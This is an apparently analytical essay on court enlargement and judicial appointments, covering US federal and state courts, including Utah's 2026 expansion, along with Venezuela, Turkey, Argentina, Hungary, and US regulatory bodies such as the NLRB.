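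The party of the new judges is easy to predict. A study that de Figueiredo and Tiller cite found that every president since Grant had filled at least 80 percent of vacancies from his own party, with an average of 93 percent. De Figueiredo and Tiller did not test how the added judges ruled, but Cohen's estimates for appeals panels allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose an appeals bench of 100 judges, 40 of them Democratic appointees, gains 35 seats. If a Democratic president filled 93 percent of the new seats from his own party, Democratic appointees would make up about 54 percent of the bench. On Cohen's figures, the weaker litigant's chance of winning an appeal would rise by just under one percentage point.

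Even that may overstate what Democrats gained from the 1978 expansion, the largest in the table. Democrats added these judges shortly before the early 1980s, when a judge's party made little difference to published rulings in Kastellec's data. By the time party mattered more, Republican presidents were filling many of the vacancies.

### State supreme courts

State legislatures have changed the size of their high courts much more often than Congress has changed the size of the Supreme Court. Zschirnt catalogued every such change since 1789 and found that states were more likely to add seats when their politics was less competitive and when their rules for choosing and retaining judges gave them less independence.

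One explanation treats independent courts as insurance. Politicians who expect to lose power soon want courts that will restrain their successors, and they worry that the other party will answer any enlargement with one of its own. A party that expects to stay in power has less to fear. Roosevelt's position when he proposed his plan in 1937 fits this account, since Republicans did not control both Congress and the presidency for another 16 years.

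A dominant party can choose the new justices with little resistance and can expect them to remain in the majority for years. But its appointees usually hold most of the seats already, so adding more may change few votes along party lines. The party gains only if the new justices differ from its earlier appointees.

Lawmakers in 11 states proposed more than 20 bills to change the size of a high court between 2010 and 2020. Supporters of a Florida bill said they wanted to overturn a ruling against private school vouchers, and supporters of a Montana bill said they wanted to show the justices "who is in charge". Only two bills passed, both in 2016 under Republicans. Arizona's court grew from five justices to seven, and Georgia's from seven to nine.

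Sponsors of the enlargements in Georgia and Arizona said that growing populations required more justices, but the chief justices of both courts disagreed. Georgia's enlargement turned a four-to-three Democratic majority into a five-to-four Republican one. Arizona's court already had a four-to-one Republican majority, which some Republicans considered not conservative enough.

Published comparisons of the two courts before and after 2016 cover the number of rulings more than who wins. According to Newsday, Arizona's court now issues slightly more rulings a year than it did before, and Georgia's issues slightly fewer. Several Arizona justices said the larger court was at first less efficient because more people had to review each opinion.

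The added seats did determine the outcome of one prominent Arizona case. In April 2024 the court ruled four to two that the state could enforce a near-total abortion ban dating from 1864. John Lopez, who wrote the opinion, and Kathryn King, who joined it, held the two seats added in 2016. The other four justices who took part split two to two. Many of the state's Republicans no longer wanted such a ruling, and the Legislature repealed the ban the following month. A single case is poor evidence of a general shift, and Howell found no clear shift in intermediate appeals courts.

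### Utah in 2026

The ruling that most angered Utah's Republican lawmakers came in July 2024. Voters had passed Proposition 4 in 2018 to create an independent redistricting commission and ban partisan gerrymandering. The Legislature largely repealed it in 2020 and drew its own congressional map. The plaintiffs argued that the constitutional right to pass initiatives means little if lawmakers can undo them (Gehrke, 2026, *A new Supreme Court justice signed the petition to repeal Prop 4*). All five justices agreed with them.

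An observer would not have predicted that vote from the party that appointed the justices. Republican governors had appointed all five, and Governor Spencer Cox had chosen two of them, Diana Hagen and Jill Pohlman. When Cox signed the bill adding two seats in January 2026, he cited these Republican appointments as evidence that the change was not political, and said it would bring Utah into line with other states of its size. Chief Justice Matthew Durrant told lawmakers that the court had "essentially no backlog".

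Two new votes could not have reversed a unanimous ruling by five justices. Three departures made a reversal possible.

| Date | What changed | Justices from the 2024 ruling | Newer justices |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Unanimous ruling on Proposition 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Late 2025 | John Nielsen replaces John Pearce, who retired | 4 | 1 |
| June 2026 | Jay Jorgensen and Stephen Dent fill the new seats, after Hagen's resignation in May | 3 | 3 |
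| September 2026 | Matthew Bell and Michael Menssen fill the seats of Durrant, who retired in August, and Hagen | 2 | 5 |

Only Pohlman and Paige Petersen remain from the court that ruled in 2024. If Hagen and Durrant had stayed, four of its five justices would have remained, and they could still have outvoted Nielsen and the two justices in the new seats. Cox has now appointed six of the seven members, according to KPCW's *Senate confirms 2 more Utah Supreme Court justices* (2026).

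Accounts differ on why Hagen left. KSL reported that she resigned amid allegations of misconduct. Mother Jones' *Utah—yes, Utah—sends a Democrat to Congress* (2026) attributes her resignation to Republicans' personal attacks on her and another justice who had joined the unanimous ruling. In April the chair of the state Republican Party had told the judges, "We're coming for you." If Mother Jones is right, pressure did more than the enlargement to make a new majority possible, because it opened the seat of a justice who had supported the ruling.

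The newcomers' records were only moderately useful for predicting their votes. Neither Jorgensen nor Dent had been a judge. Utah State Bar's *Gov. Cox announces appointments of Jay Jorgensen and Stephen Dent* (2026) lists Jorgensen's early clerkships with two prominent conservatives, William Rehnquist and Samuel Alito. Dent had clerked for two federal judges whom President Obama appointed.

Bell and Menssen shared an originalist philosophy but disagreed about the court's role when senators questioned them. Woodruff reports in *Is the Utah Supreme Court a check on the Legislature?* that Menssen thought the court checks lawmakers where constitutional rights are at stake. Bell said, "I don't view myself as a check on the Legislature", and thought the constitution itself was the check on all three branches. Both said nobody in state government had asked how they would rule on particular matters.

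#### The October hearings

The enlarged court held its first high-profile hearings on 5 October, on a law that lets the state move suits challenging its statutes from a single trial judge to a panel of three drawn at random. Plaintiffs in suits over abortion, redistricting and fossil fuels argued that the Utah Constitution did not let the Legislature create such panels. The justices had to decide whether the panels were lawful, not who should win the suits.

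UPR's *A panel of judges made to hear Utah constitutional lawsuits* reports that Jorgensen interrupted Planned Parenthood's lawyer within a minute. After she said that the panels were meant to solve problems that did not exist, he asked, "Who are we to tell the Legislature what problems exist in society?" Dent asked why the Legislature needed express permission, since a state constitution limits power instead of granting it. Petersen, who was on the court before the enlargement, worried that the law took cases away from trial judges without letting them rule on the transfer, and that it had delayed the abortion suit.

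An observer might have expected these questions from the new and old members. But KSL's *Utah Supreme Court weighs 'constitutional panel' lawmakers created to hear some cases* reported that some justices also pressed the state's lawyers on what limits lawmakers would face if the court accepted the state's argument, though judges often test arguments they later accept.

Pohlman also pointed out that if the court strikes down the panels, another provision automatically creates a separate Constitutional Court with exclusive power to hear such suits. A commission appointed by the governor would choose that court's judges. The Legislature had thus prepared another way to change who decides these suits, in case the justices it had just confirmed ruled against it.

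#### Who may sit

Nielsen, the new justice whose views on redistricting were easiest to predict, recused himself from the redistricting case, and a trial judge, Joseph Bean, took his place. As a lawyer, Nielsen had filed a brief for the Utah Republican Party supporting the Legislature and had coordinated legal strategy with it. The court first said he could stay on the abortion case, but he later withdrew because he had represented an anti-abortion group.

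The plaintiffs tried to remove Menssen from the case because he had signed the repeal petition. They argued that the ruling on the panels would determine who hears future challenges to Proposition 4. The Legislature's lawyers answered that the plaintiffs had alleged no actual bias and that the panels raised a separate question. An order of 1 December kept Menssen on the case with little explanation. KSL says Pohlman signed it as interim chief justice.

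Past work for one side makes a candidate's vote easier to predict, but it can keep the candidate off the cases the appointer cares about. Without Nielsen, four of the seven people deciding the redistricting case had been appointed in 2026. Disqualifying Menssen would have reduced that number to three and brought in another lower-court judge.

#### What a ruling would show

The court had not ruled in any of the three cases by 4 December 2026. A decision upholding the panels would be the strongest evidence that the new members affected the outcome if the four appointees of 2026 formed the majority and Pohlman and Petersen dissented. If Pohlman and Petersen joined a ruling for the Legislature, it would be weak evidence of such an effect. Even a split between the new and old members would not prove that the old court would have ruled differently, because it never voted on the question. Dent's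 point about constitutions limiting power is also an ordinary legal argument that a judge might accept without caring who wins.

A decision striking down the panels would be more informative. In the redistricting and abortion cases, at least one of the four appointees of 2026 would have to vote against the Legislature, even if Bean, Pohlman and Petersen all did so. In the fossil fuel case, where Nielsen took part, at least two of the five newer justices would have to vote against it. The automatic creation of a new court would make the decision harder to interpret, since a justice might find it easier to rule against lawmakers who had already arranged a substitute.

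The three cases also form a small natural experiment. They raise much the same question on the same day before the same six members, with Bean as the seventh in two cases and Nielsen in the other. If Nielsen's case came out differently from the other two, the choice of seventh member would be a likely cause, although the court will probably try to give one answer for all three.

The appeal over the congressional map is a better comparison with the past if the Legislature uses it to challenge the 2024 ruling. FOX 13's *One of Utah's new Supreme Court justices signed a Prop. 4 repeal* reported in the autumn that another appeal was before the court. Five justices are on record as accepting the principle behind Proposition 4's protection, so if new justices reversed that ruling over the dissents of Pohlman and Petersen, the result would closely resemble Knox v. Lee.

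Nielsen has recused himself from the Proposition 4 case, so to win, the Legislature would need the votes of all four 2026 appointees, or of three of them and the substitute judge. If it needed all four, and each independently had a 70 percent chance of voting in its favor, it would win about one time in four. In the 2026 election, the Democrat Ben McAdams won a seat under the new map with more than 70 percent of the vote.

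## Court enlargements and takeovers in other countries

American lawmakers who enlarge a court usually leave its sitting judges alone. Governments elsewhere have often added seats while also removing judges, changing their terms of office or cutting the court's powers. A government that combines these changes can expect more favourable rulings than it would get from new seats alone, but the combination makes it hard to tell which change affected the rulings.

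| Country | Seats | Who filled them | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 2004 | 20 to 32 | National Assembly, if necessary by simple majority | New powers to suspend justices and cancel appointments; three justices gone within about two months |
| Turkey, 2010 | 11, plus four substitutes, to 17 | President (14 seats) and parliament (three) | Twelve-year terms; a purge of the judiciary after July 2016 |
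| Argentina, 1990 | Five to nine | President, with the Senate's consent | Two resignations |
| Hungary, 2010–2013 | 11 to 15 | Parliament, by a two-thirds majority the government held | Longer terms, narrower powers, earlier rulings stripped of force |

### Why Venezuela's justices ruled against Chávez

Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in 1999, and a new constitution that year created a Supreme Court of 20 justices. The assembly that wrote the constitution chose them almost unanimously. According to Caracas Chronicles' *How Independent is Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice?*, most of the justices sympathised with Chávez.

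In April 2002 a coup briefly removed Chávez from power. That August, the court voted 11 to 9 to drop proceedings against four senior officers accused of taking part. Human Rights Watch's *The Courts* reports that the majority found too little evidence to open a criminal investigation.

According to Caracas Chronicles, many of the justices were loyal to Luis Miquilena, Chávez's right-hand man, and defected with him when he turned against Chávez after the killings in Caracas on the day of the coup. If that is right, Chávez misjudged whom his appointees would follow, and an appointer who lets an ally find the candidates may get judges loyal to the ally.

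Another explanation is the strategic account, in which judges anticipate punishment and reward. A government that had just lost power, even briefly, must have looked fragile. Removing a justice also required two-thirds of the National Assembly, where Chávez had only a slim majority. Both explanations predict the same votes, so we cannot tell from the ruling which is right.

The result may also have depended on which justices sat. Before the ruling, the court disqualified two justices who supported Chávez and brought in substitutes. If both substitutes voted with the majority, and the two disqualified justices would have voted with the minority, the original 20 members would have ruled 11 to 9 for Chávez.

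### New seats and removals in 2004

By early 2004, Venezuelan lawyers generally thought the Supreme Court was evenly split between Chávez's allies and his opponents. But the court worked through six chambers, and the opposition had a majority in the electoral chamber while the government had one in the constitutional chamber.

The two chambers clashed over a petition for a referendum to remove Chávez. In March the national electoral council rejected 876,017 of about 2.7 million signatures, which left the petition with too few. The electoral chamber ruled that the signatures were valid, but the constitutional chamber overruled it a week later.

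In May the National Assembly passed a law that added two justices to each chamber. If a candidate failed to win two-thirds of the Assembly in three votes, a simple majority could elect them on the fourth. With a court split ten to ten, 12 loyal new justices would give the government 22 of the 32 votes, even if no sitting justice left.

The law also made justices easier to remove. The Assembly could now cancel an appointment by simple majority if, for instance, a justice's "public attitude" harmed the court's prestige. A council of three officials could have a justice suspended by unanimously finding a serious offence, such as making decisions that damaged "the interests of the Nation". The suspension could last indefinitely if the Assembly never held the impeachment vote. One pro-government legislator said the law would rid the court of ten justices who she claimed had backed the coup.

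In June the Assembly removed Franklin Arrieche, who had written the ruling on the coup, officially for giving false information about his qualifications. In July the two permanent members of the electoral chamber who had backed the signatures, Alberto Martini and Rafael Hernández, resigned while facing possible suspension. In December the Assembly filled the three vacancies and the 12 new seats with political allies. Human Rights Watch's account implies 15 appointments, while Caracas Chronicles gives 17.

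Human Rights Watch's *Separation of Powers Under Assault*, written before anyone filled the new seats, forecast that justices sympathetic to the government would end up controlling each chamber. It singled out the electoral chamber, where two new members and the chamber's third justice could outvote the opposition's two. Anyone who knew the voting rule and the Assembly's majority could have made the same forecast. The timing was less obvious, because removals helped the government months before the extra seats did. The referendum took place in August, after the critics had gone but before the new members arrived.

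A few months after Arrieche's removal, the constitutional chamber revoked the ruling on the coup. Over the next few years, the enlarged court dismissed hundreds of lower-court judges and gave hundreds of others permanent posts.

### What 45,474 decisions show

Four Venezuelan lawyers, Antonio Canova, Luis Herrera, Rosa Rodríguez and Giuseppe Graterol, examined decisions made by three of the court's six chambers from 2005 to 2013. Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* reduced their findings to the statement that the court had never ruled against the government. This sounds overwhelming because the lawyers had counted 45,474 decisions.

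Most of those decisions gave the court no opportunity to rule against the government. The lawyers counted every decision by the three chambers, not just disputes with the state. Their breakdown appears in the *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015), which Un Estado de Derecho, their association of law professors and practising lawyers, submitted to the UN Human Rights Committee. In the constitutional chamber, 9 percent of 20,798 decisions concerned direct challenges to public authorities. In the political-administrative chamber, which hears suits against government bodies, 1,887 of 22,813 decisions settled the substance of a case. The electoral chamber made 1,863 decisions, but only 50 resolved disputes over elections to public office. Most of its other final judgments concerned unions, professional bodies, universities and recreational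 clubs.

The results look different when separated by type of case. The figures for the constitutional chamber are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Type of case, 2005–2013 | Number | Granted in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional challenges to public authorities | about 1,870 | 7% |
| Suits to annul official acts | 1,197 | 10% |
| Claims for money from public bodies | 363 | 25% |
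| Private parties' requests for urgent orders against public bodies | 966 | 2% |
| Public bodies' requests for urgent orders against private parties | 100 | 99% |
| Disputes over public elections | 50 | 24% |

Claimants therefore did win cases against public bodies. They won 7 percent of constitutional cases overall, but the chamber dismissed about three-quarters of these challenges without deciding the substance. When it did decide the substance, claimants won about three in ten.

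Most of the suits to annul legislation targeted state laws and municipal ordinances. The chamber also struck down parts of several national laws, including some discriminatory ones, and upheld two challenges to presidential decrees, one on ports and one on the attorney general's office. Un Estado de Derecho nevertheless states a few pages later that the chamber had annulled none of the president's acts.

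The lawyers' narrower findings are more persuasive. In nine years, the constitutional chamber never upheld a claim that the president had violated someone's constitutional rights. It never struck down a national law that expanded the government's powers or dealt with a subject the government had declared strategic. The political-administrative chamber never ruled against an official act if a senior official had publicly taken a position on it. The lawyers were harsh critics of the government and had to judge for themselves which subjects counted as strategic, but it is easier to check whether an official had spoken publicly.

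The study has no figures from before 2005, so it can't show how far win rates fell, and they may never have been high. Human Rights Watch describes the courts that Chávez inherited as corrupt and politicised, and in a 1998 survey only 0.8 percent of Venezuelans expressed confidence in the judiciary. The constitutional chamber also had a pro-Chávez majority before the enlargement. The best available comparison uses a few major disputes. In the two years before the law, the full court ruled against the government on the coup, and the electoral chamber did so on the referendum. The study found no comparable defeat in the nine years from 2005.

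The successful plaintiffs were seldom those with the most to fear from the government. In the political-administrative chamber, they were mostly workers, elderly or disabled people, charities and small firms, and no award exceeded $200,000. In the electoral chamber, no national party brought any of the 12 successful suits. Nine of the 12 were between the government's side and the opposition's. The government's side won eight of these, and the opposition's won one, against a small party then allied with Chávez.

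The electoral chamber also issued fewer final judgments on public elections, with 45 from 2005 to 2009 and five from 2010 to 2013. Opponents who expected to lose may have stopped suing, which would hide the full effect of the change in membership. But the constitutional chamber also took over important election cases, including the challenges to the presidential election of April 2013, so the drop does not measure how many opponents stopped suing.

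### Turkey's enlargement of 2010

Turkey's Constitutional Court had repeatedly obstructed the AKP, the conservative party that has governed since 2002. In 2007 the court cancelled a parliamentary vote that would have made the party's candidate, Abdullah Gül, president. In 2008 it struck down a constitutional amendment allowing women to wear headscarves at universities. By then Gül had become president, which gave him the power to appoint the court's members.

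In September 2010 Turkish voters approved a package of constitutional amendments that replaced the Constitutional Court's 11 regular and four substitute members with 17 regular ones. The substitutes became regular members, and parliament elected two new members. Retirements changed the membership more than the enlargement did, since five members were due to leave in 2010, which would bring the number of newcomers to seven in about a year. By early 2012 President Gül's appointees held ten of the 17 seats. He would have filled some of those seats without the amendments, as Roosevelt did in the United States after his plan to enlarge the Supreme Court failed.

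New members received a single twelve-year term, while sitting members could stay until age 65. The same package enlarged the council that appoints and disciplines ordinary judges, from seven members to 22. Some scholars predicted that conservatives would fill the Constitutional Court, while others thought the changes would open it to a wider range of judges. The Council of Europe welcomed the reform of the judicial council as a step towards democracy.

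Varol, Garoupa and Dalla Pellegrina (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Judicial Transformation in Turkey*, analyzed 200 randomly selected cases from 2007 to 2014. The court's ideological position became more conservative in 2010, and the shift grew over time, but case outcomes did not change by a statistically significant amount.

Şener's master's thesis at Sabancı University in Istanbul, *The Impact of the Compositional Change on the Decisions* (2018), examined a narrower set of disputes in more depth. It covered all 274 suits from 2002 to 2016 in which opposition parties asked the court to annul AKP legislation. Many challenged several provisions, so the court made 1,873 rulings, in which its members cast 26,689 votes.

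Members voted to strike down the challenged provision 36 percent of the time before the amendments and 20 percent afterwards. Outcomes appear to have changed almost as much. Cases in which the court struck down a provision accounted for 32 percent of all votes cast before the amendments and 18 percent afterwards. Because the number of members voting was fairly stable within each period, the share of provisions that the court struck down must have fallen by roughly 14 percentage points.

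Şener also scored each member on two ideological scales, based on votes in other kinds of case. One ran from liberal to conservative. The other measured how far a member defended the secular state ideology associated with Turkey's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. After 2010, the chance that a member would vote to strike down a provision fell from 44 to 31 percent at the liberal end of the first scale and from 27 to 16 percent at the conservative end. Something other than the arrival of more conservative members therefore seems to have reduced votes against the government.

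### How the Turkish findings fit together

The 200 cases may have been too few to reveal a change in outcomes. Suppose half came from before the amendments and half from after, and the court's true rate of striking down laws fell from 32 to 18 percent, as in Şener's data. The usual significance test would still miss the change more than one time in three. If the rate had fallen only from 25 to 18 percent, the test would miss it nearly four times in five. A shift in voting is easier to detect because 200 rulings by an 11-member court contain 2,200 votes.

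The kind of case also matters. Opposition parties brought only 274 suits in 15 years, while the court decided about 1,900 constitutional cases between 2000 and 2016. Most of the others were referrals from lower courts that had doubts about a law. If Varol and colleagues drew from the whole caseload, their sample would be mostly these referrals, in which the government often has less at stake. A large drop in opposition victories would then barely change the average.

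Votes can also shift without changing who wins. About six in ten of the votes in Şener's data came from unanimous rulings, in which one or two switched votes would not have changed the result.

Changes in the opposition's suits could explain part of Şener's result. Judging by the number of votes, the court ruled on about 80 challenged provisions a year before the amendments and about 190 a year afterwards. Opposition lawyers may have begun challenging more provisions where they had less chance of success. Şener's scores can't rule this out, because they describe the members, not the merits of each challenge.

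The enlarged court still ruled against the government sometimes. It struck down a law that would have given the justice minister control of the judicial council, and one of its rulings led to the release of two journalists charged with publishing state secrets. In 2014 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, told its members to take off their robes if they wanted to do politics. In Şener's model for the years after the amendments, which controls for the members' scores and backgrounds, the chance of a vote against the government rose from year to year.

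After an attempted coup in July 2016, Turkey's government purged judges and prosecutors across the country. The authorities jailed two members of the Constitutional Court, accusing them of belonging to the Gülen movement, a religious network the government blamed for the attempt. Varol and colleagues studied cases up to two years before the purge, and Şener studied cases up to a few months after it, so neither study can show much about its effect.

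Aydin-Cakir's *Between Ideology, Strategy, and Polarization* covers the whole period, with 8,147 cases from 2002 to 2024. She distinguishes three ways packing can change votes. It adds government partisans to the court, shows all members how strong the government is, and makes the court more polarised, which affects how members deliberate and form majorities. Members aligned with the government voted differently from the others, but political pressure and polarisation affected how much their ideology showed in their votes. Outcomes could therefore have changed little by 2014 but greatly a few years later.

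Bahceci and Yolcu (2022), in *From an Illiberal Posture To an Anti-Liberal Other*, reached a similar conclusion about timing. They found that before 2010 some members did not follow the president who had appointed them. This became less common afterwards, and some members became loyal to the president, especially from 2017. Because they chose which rulings to discuss, their evidence is better for describing this change than for measuring it.

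In *Populist constitutional backsliding and judicial independence*, Garoupa and Spruk compared Turkey after its 2010 reforms with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other Mediterranean countries chosen to resemble Turkey before the reforms, to estimate what would have happened to Turkish courts without them. Turkey's judicial independence fell sharply below that of the combination and stayed there. An earlier version of the paper (2024) estimated that the high courts' independence fell by an average of 1.2 points on its index, with an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 1.8.

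Researchers normally keep the weights on comparison countries between zero and one, so that the comparison is an average of real countries. For some measures, the 2024 version gave Jordan a weight above one and Algeria a weight below zero, so its estimates rely on extrapolation, which can make them less reliable. Such indexes also depend on experts' ratings, and an expert who knows that a government has packed a court may rate the court as less independent whatever it decides. The result is therefore better evidence of a decline in the courts' standing than of a change in who wins cases.

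### Argentina's "automatic majority"

Carlos Menem enlarged Argentina's Supreme Court in 1990 to win judicial support for sweeping pro-market reforms, according to *Court-packing and democratic decay*. Argentines came to call the bloc that supported him the "automatic majority". Helmke's figures show that the justices still cast 40 percent of their votes against the government in 1993, so their rulings were less predictable than the label suggests.

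Those two descriptions can both be true. If five of nine justices always side with the government and the other four always oppose it, 44 percent of the votes go against the government, but it wins every case. If the justices always agree and rule against the government in a quarter of cases, only 25 percent of the votes go against it, but it loses more often. Helmke's vote shares are good evidence of how individual justices responded to political change, but they don't show whether the nickname was accurate.

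Iaryczower, Spiller and Tommasi used data on constitutional rulings to study whether justices upheld the government's laws and decrees, which is closer to what Menem wanted to know. In their estimates, a president did better when justices were politically aligned with him and when he controlled Congress, and Menem had both advantages. If his party lost Congress, he would still have his appointees, but on Helmke's account of strategic defection even they might begin to rule against a weakening government.

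Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri (2023) argue in *Court-packing and democratic decay* that packing a court does not necessarily weaken democracy, and Argentina under Menem is one of their examples. Menem left office in 1999. After the 2003 election, President Néstor Kirchner, from Menem's own party, pushed to remove the court's pro-Menem "automatic majority", and within about two years all five of its remaining members had resigned or lost their seats. In 2006 Congress voted to return the court to five seats. A judge who foresaw this in the late 1990s would have had good reason to seek the favor of politicians other than Menem.

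### Hungary without removals

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to change the constitution and elect Constitutional Court judges alone. Nominations had previously required agreement between government and opposition parties. The new majority changed the nominating committee to reflect each party's share of seats in parliament, which let the majority also nominate judges alone. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 members to 15, and it later extended judges' terms from nine years to twelve. By spring 2013, judges chosen under the new rules held a majority on the court.

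Hungary's government did not remove any sitting constitutional judges, which allows a comparison that is not possible for Venezuela. Judges nominated by the governing parties voted on the same cases as judges nominated under the old rules, so differences between cases cannot explain a gap in how the two groups voted. But if the judges nominated under the old rules also became more cautious, the gap would understate how much the court had changed.

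Parliament was also changing what the court could decide, which makes the court's rulings before and after 2013 harder to compare. In October 2010 the judges struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay for public employees. Parliament responded by barring them from reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget. From 2012, ordinary citizens could no longer challenge a law that did not affect them. In March 2013, shortly before the government's nominees became the majority, a constitutional amendment ended the legal force of older rulings and stopped the court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments. Under these restrictions, even a court with unchanged membership would have ruled against the government less often.

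### New members or fear of removal

When a court's rulings change before any new members arrive, something else must have changed them. In 2002 Venezuela's Supreme Court blocked the National Assembly from removing Arrieche, and its order was still in force when the Assembly tried again in June 2004. He appealed again, and the constitutional chamber rejected his petition, though no justice had yet been added. The chamber reasoned that the Assembly was applying the new law, so the chamber's members may have believed they were following the rules, but the constitution still required a two-thirds vote to remove a justice. The two justices who resigned the next month were facing suspension, so their resignations are clearer evidence of fear.

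From 2005 onwards, Venezuela's government had allies in about 25 of the court's 32 seats, so it could have won its important cases even if every justice had felt secure. The court's rulings a decade later suggest that these appointees were strongly loyal. In December 2015 the opposition won the National Assembly, which would have given judges worried about the next government a reason to hedge, as Argentina's judges had. Instead the court suspended three opposition legislators, ending the opposition's two-thirds majority, and then declared the Assembly in contempt. Caracas Chronicles counts 145 rulings against that Assembly by January 2021. But President Nicolás Maduro still controlled the rest of the state, so the justices might have ruled the same way out of fear.

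Şener's vote totals allow a rough division for Turkey, because they separate members appointed before the amendments from those appointed afterwards.

| Who voted, and when | Share of votes to strike down AKP legislation |
|---|---|
| All members, before the amendments | 36% |
| Earlier appointees, after the amendments | 25% |
| Later appointees, after the amendments | 16% |
| All members, after the amendments | 20% |

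If the later appointees had voted like the earlier ones, the overall share would still have fallen from 36 to 25 percent. Their different voting explains only about 5 of the 16 percentage points of the drop. The other 11 points appear among members who already held seats when the amendments passed. Weaker suits by the opposition or fear of a stronger government could have caused that part of the drop. The group of earlier appointees also changed over time, since several members hostile to the AKP had retired by 2010 and Gül had already begun to replace them.

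The arrests of 2016 gave Turkish judges a much stronger reason for fear. Gül had appointed both jailed members, so being the governing party's choice was no protection. The greater loyalty that Bahceci and Yolcu observed from 2017 could be a response to those arrests. But Erdoğan, who became president in 2014, was also filling seats as they fell vacant. His first appointees had cast only 375 votes in Şener's data by the end of 2016, and just 7 percent of those were to strike down a provision. A court with more members like them would have moved towards the government even without the arrests.

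## Regulatory commissions and patent panels

A regulatory commission is a small group of officials who write rules, bring cases and judge disputes in one field. Presidents remake these bodies every few years, so researchers can study many changes of majority instead of the one or two usually available for a supreme court. The two American commissions they study most often are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices mergers and unfair business practices, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which decides disputes between employers, workers and unions.

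### How commissions differ from courts

Commissioners serve short fixed terms. The FTC may have up to five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court rules FTC removal protections are unconstitutional, overruling Humphrey’s executor*, 2026). The NLRB's five members serve five-year terms, one of which ends every year. No statute limits how many can belong to one party, but Barudi (2024) traces a tradition of three-to-two splits back to Eisenhower's second term.

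Commissions also rely on staff to prepare cases. At the NLRB, a general counsel prosecutes unfair labor practice cases, and the president appoints that person separately from the board's members. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board, General Counsel Forge Different Paths to Same Goal* explains that the board makes policy almost entirely by deciding cases, and that the general counsel can use prosecutions to ask it to drop a precedent. A new general counsel can therefore change what the board hears even while its membership stays the same.

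The chair has a similar influence, directing the staff and largely deciding what comes up for a vote. The president can choose a new chair from the sitting members without Senate approval. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, Democrats outnumbered Republicans on the FTC by three to two, but he replaced the chair on his first day.

Control of a commission therefore tends to change in stages. Just before that inauguration, the law firm Proskauer predicted that Trump would fire the NLRB's general counsel at once, as President Biden had done in 2021, but called the date when the board's majority would flip "far less certain". Board members do not have to resign when the presidency changes party, as the National Law Review points out, so a majority chosen by the previous president can keep ruling for some time.

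Suppose a new president is waiting to replace a member of a hostile three-to-two majority. Suppose also that members leave only when their terms end, one each year, and that the hostile members' terms are as likely as the others' to end first. The chance that at least one hostile seat opens is 60 percent in the first year, 90 percent by the end of the second and 100 percent by the end of the third. The Senate then has to confirm a replacement, which can take months.

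### What happened to commissions' output

In *Control and Feedback in Economic Regulation*, Moe (1985) studied how the NLRB balanced the interests of business and labor. He found that the board moved towards labor when the presidency passed from a Republican to a Democrat, and towards business when it passed the other way. But congressional committees, the courts, the board's staff and the state of the economy also had significant effects on its decisions.

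Moe also found that board members, staff, and the employers and unions who bring cases all adjusted to one another's decisions, and that this steadied the system. If the board becomes friendlier to unions, unions have reason to file weaker complaints, and staff have reason to forward more of them to the board. The board then hears weaker complaints on average, and unions' success rate falls back towards its old level.

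Suppose complaints range evenly in strength from 0 to 100. The board upholds those above 60, and staff forward those above 50, so the union side wins 80 percent of the cases it decides. New members then lower the board's standard to 40. Until the staff adjust, the union side wins every case. Once they start forwarding everything above 30, the win rate drops to about 86 percent. The long-run win rate is only about six points higher than before, although every complaint between 40 and 60 now succeeds instead of failing.

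The win rate can fail to reflect most of what an appointer has gained, as with settlements in court cases. A researcher who looked only at the first few months would make the opposite mistake and expect the early jump to last.

In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Wood and Waterman (1991) tracked a measure of output, such as the number of enforcement actions, at each of seven federal agencies. They checked whether it changed when politicians used the tools available to them in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Some of the agencies were commissions, while others had a single head whom the president could dismiss.

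All seven agencies responded to political control in some way, and output at five of them shifted immediately after a change of leadership. Wood and Waterman concluded that appointments were the most important instrument, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations. The size of the shift is harder to summarise because the agencies' outputs, such as inspections and lawsuits, have no common unit.

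The dates help separate the effect of new leaders from that of a general change in politics, since budgets and laws usually change at other times, but they don't do so completely. In four of the five agencies, the new leader arrived at the start of a presidency, when staff already knew what the new administration wanted. The measures also count agency actions, which a new chair can change by redirecting staff. A new chief justice has much less control over how many cases reach the court.

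### How the labor board reverses itself

Labor lawyers have long been able to guess which way a new labor board would move. Bethel, writing in the 1980s, called the board's actions "within limits, predictable". Observers generally regarded the Eisenhower board as favorable to management, and the Kennedy board reversed many of its decisions. When Reagan's appointees gained a majority, they too began overturning earlier rulings, "at a fast and furious pace" according to Bierman's *Reflections on the Problem of Labor Board Instability*.

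According to Barudi, appointments to the board became polarized in the Reagan years. The board had the same three-to-two split from Eisenhower's second term through Carter's presidency, but it was less polarized. Votes on the federal appeals courts also began to divide more clearly by the appointing president's party in the 1980s, so party labels became a better guide to votes on the board and the courts at about the same time.

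Biden's appointees held the majority on the NLRB from September 2021 to 16 December 2024. OnLabor's *Assessing Biden's NLRB* describes a treadmill on which each administration's appointees undo the work of the last. It reports that Biden's appointees spent much of their time reversing rulings from Trump's first term. They wrote long opinions, apparently to help the reversals survive in the appeals courts, and had less time for other work.

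Two disputes show the pattern. One concerns employees who use abusive language during protected activity, such as an argument with a manager over working conditions. The other concerns employers who change working conditions during a contract without first bargaining with the union.

| Question | Majority appointed by Trump | Majority appointed by Biden |
|---|---|---|
| May an employer punish an abusive outburst? | General Motors, 2020: yes, if it would have punished the same conduct elsewhere | Lion Elastomers, 2023: it depends on the setting, under tests that can protect the employee |
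| May an employer change conditions without bargaining? | MV Transportation, 2019: yes, if the contract's ordinary wording covers the change | Endurance, 2024: only if the union clearly gave up its right to bargain |

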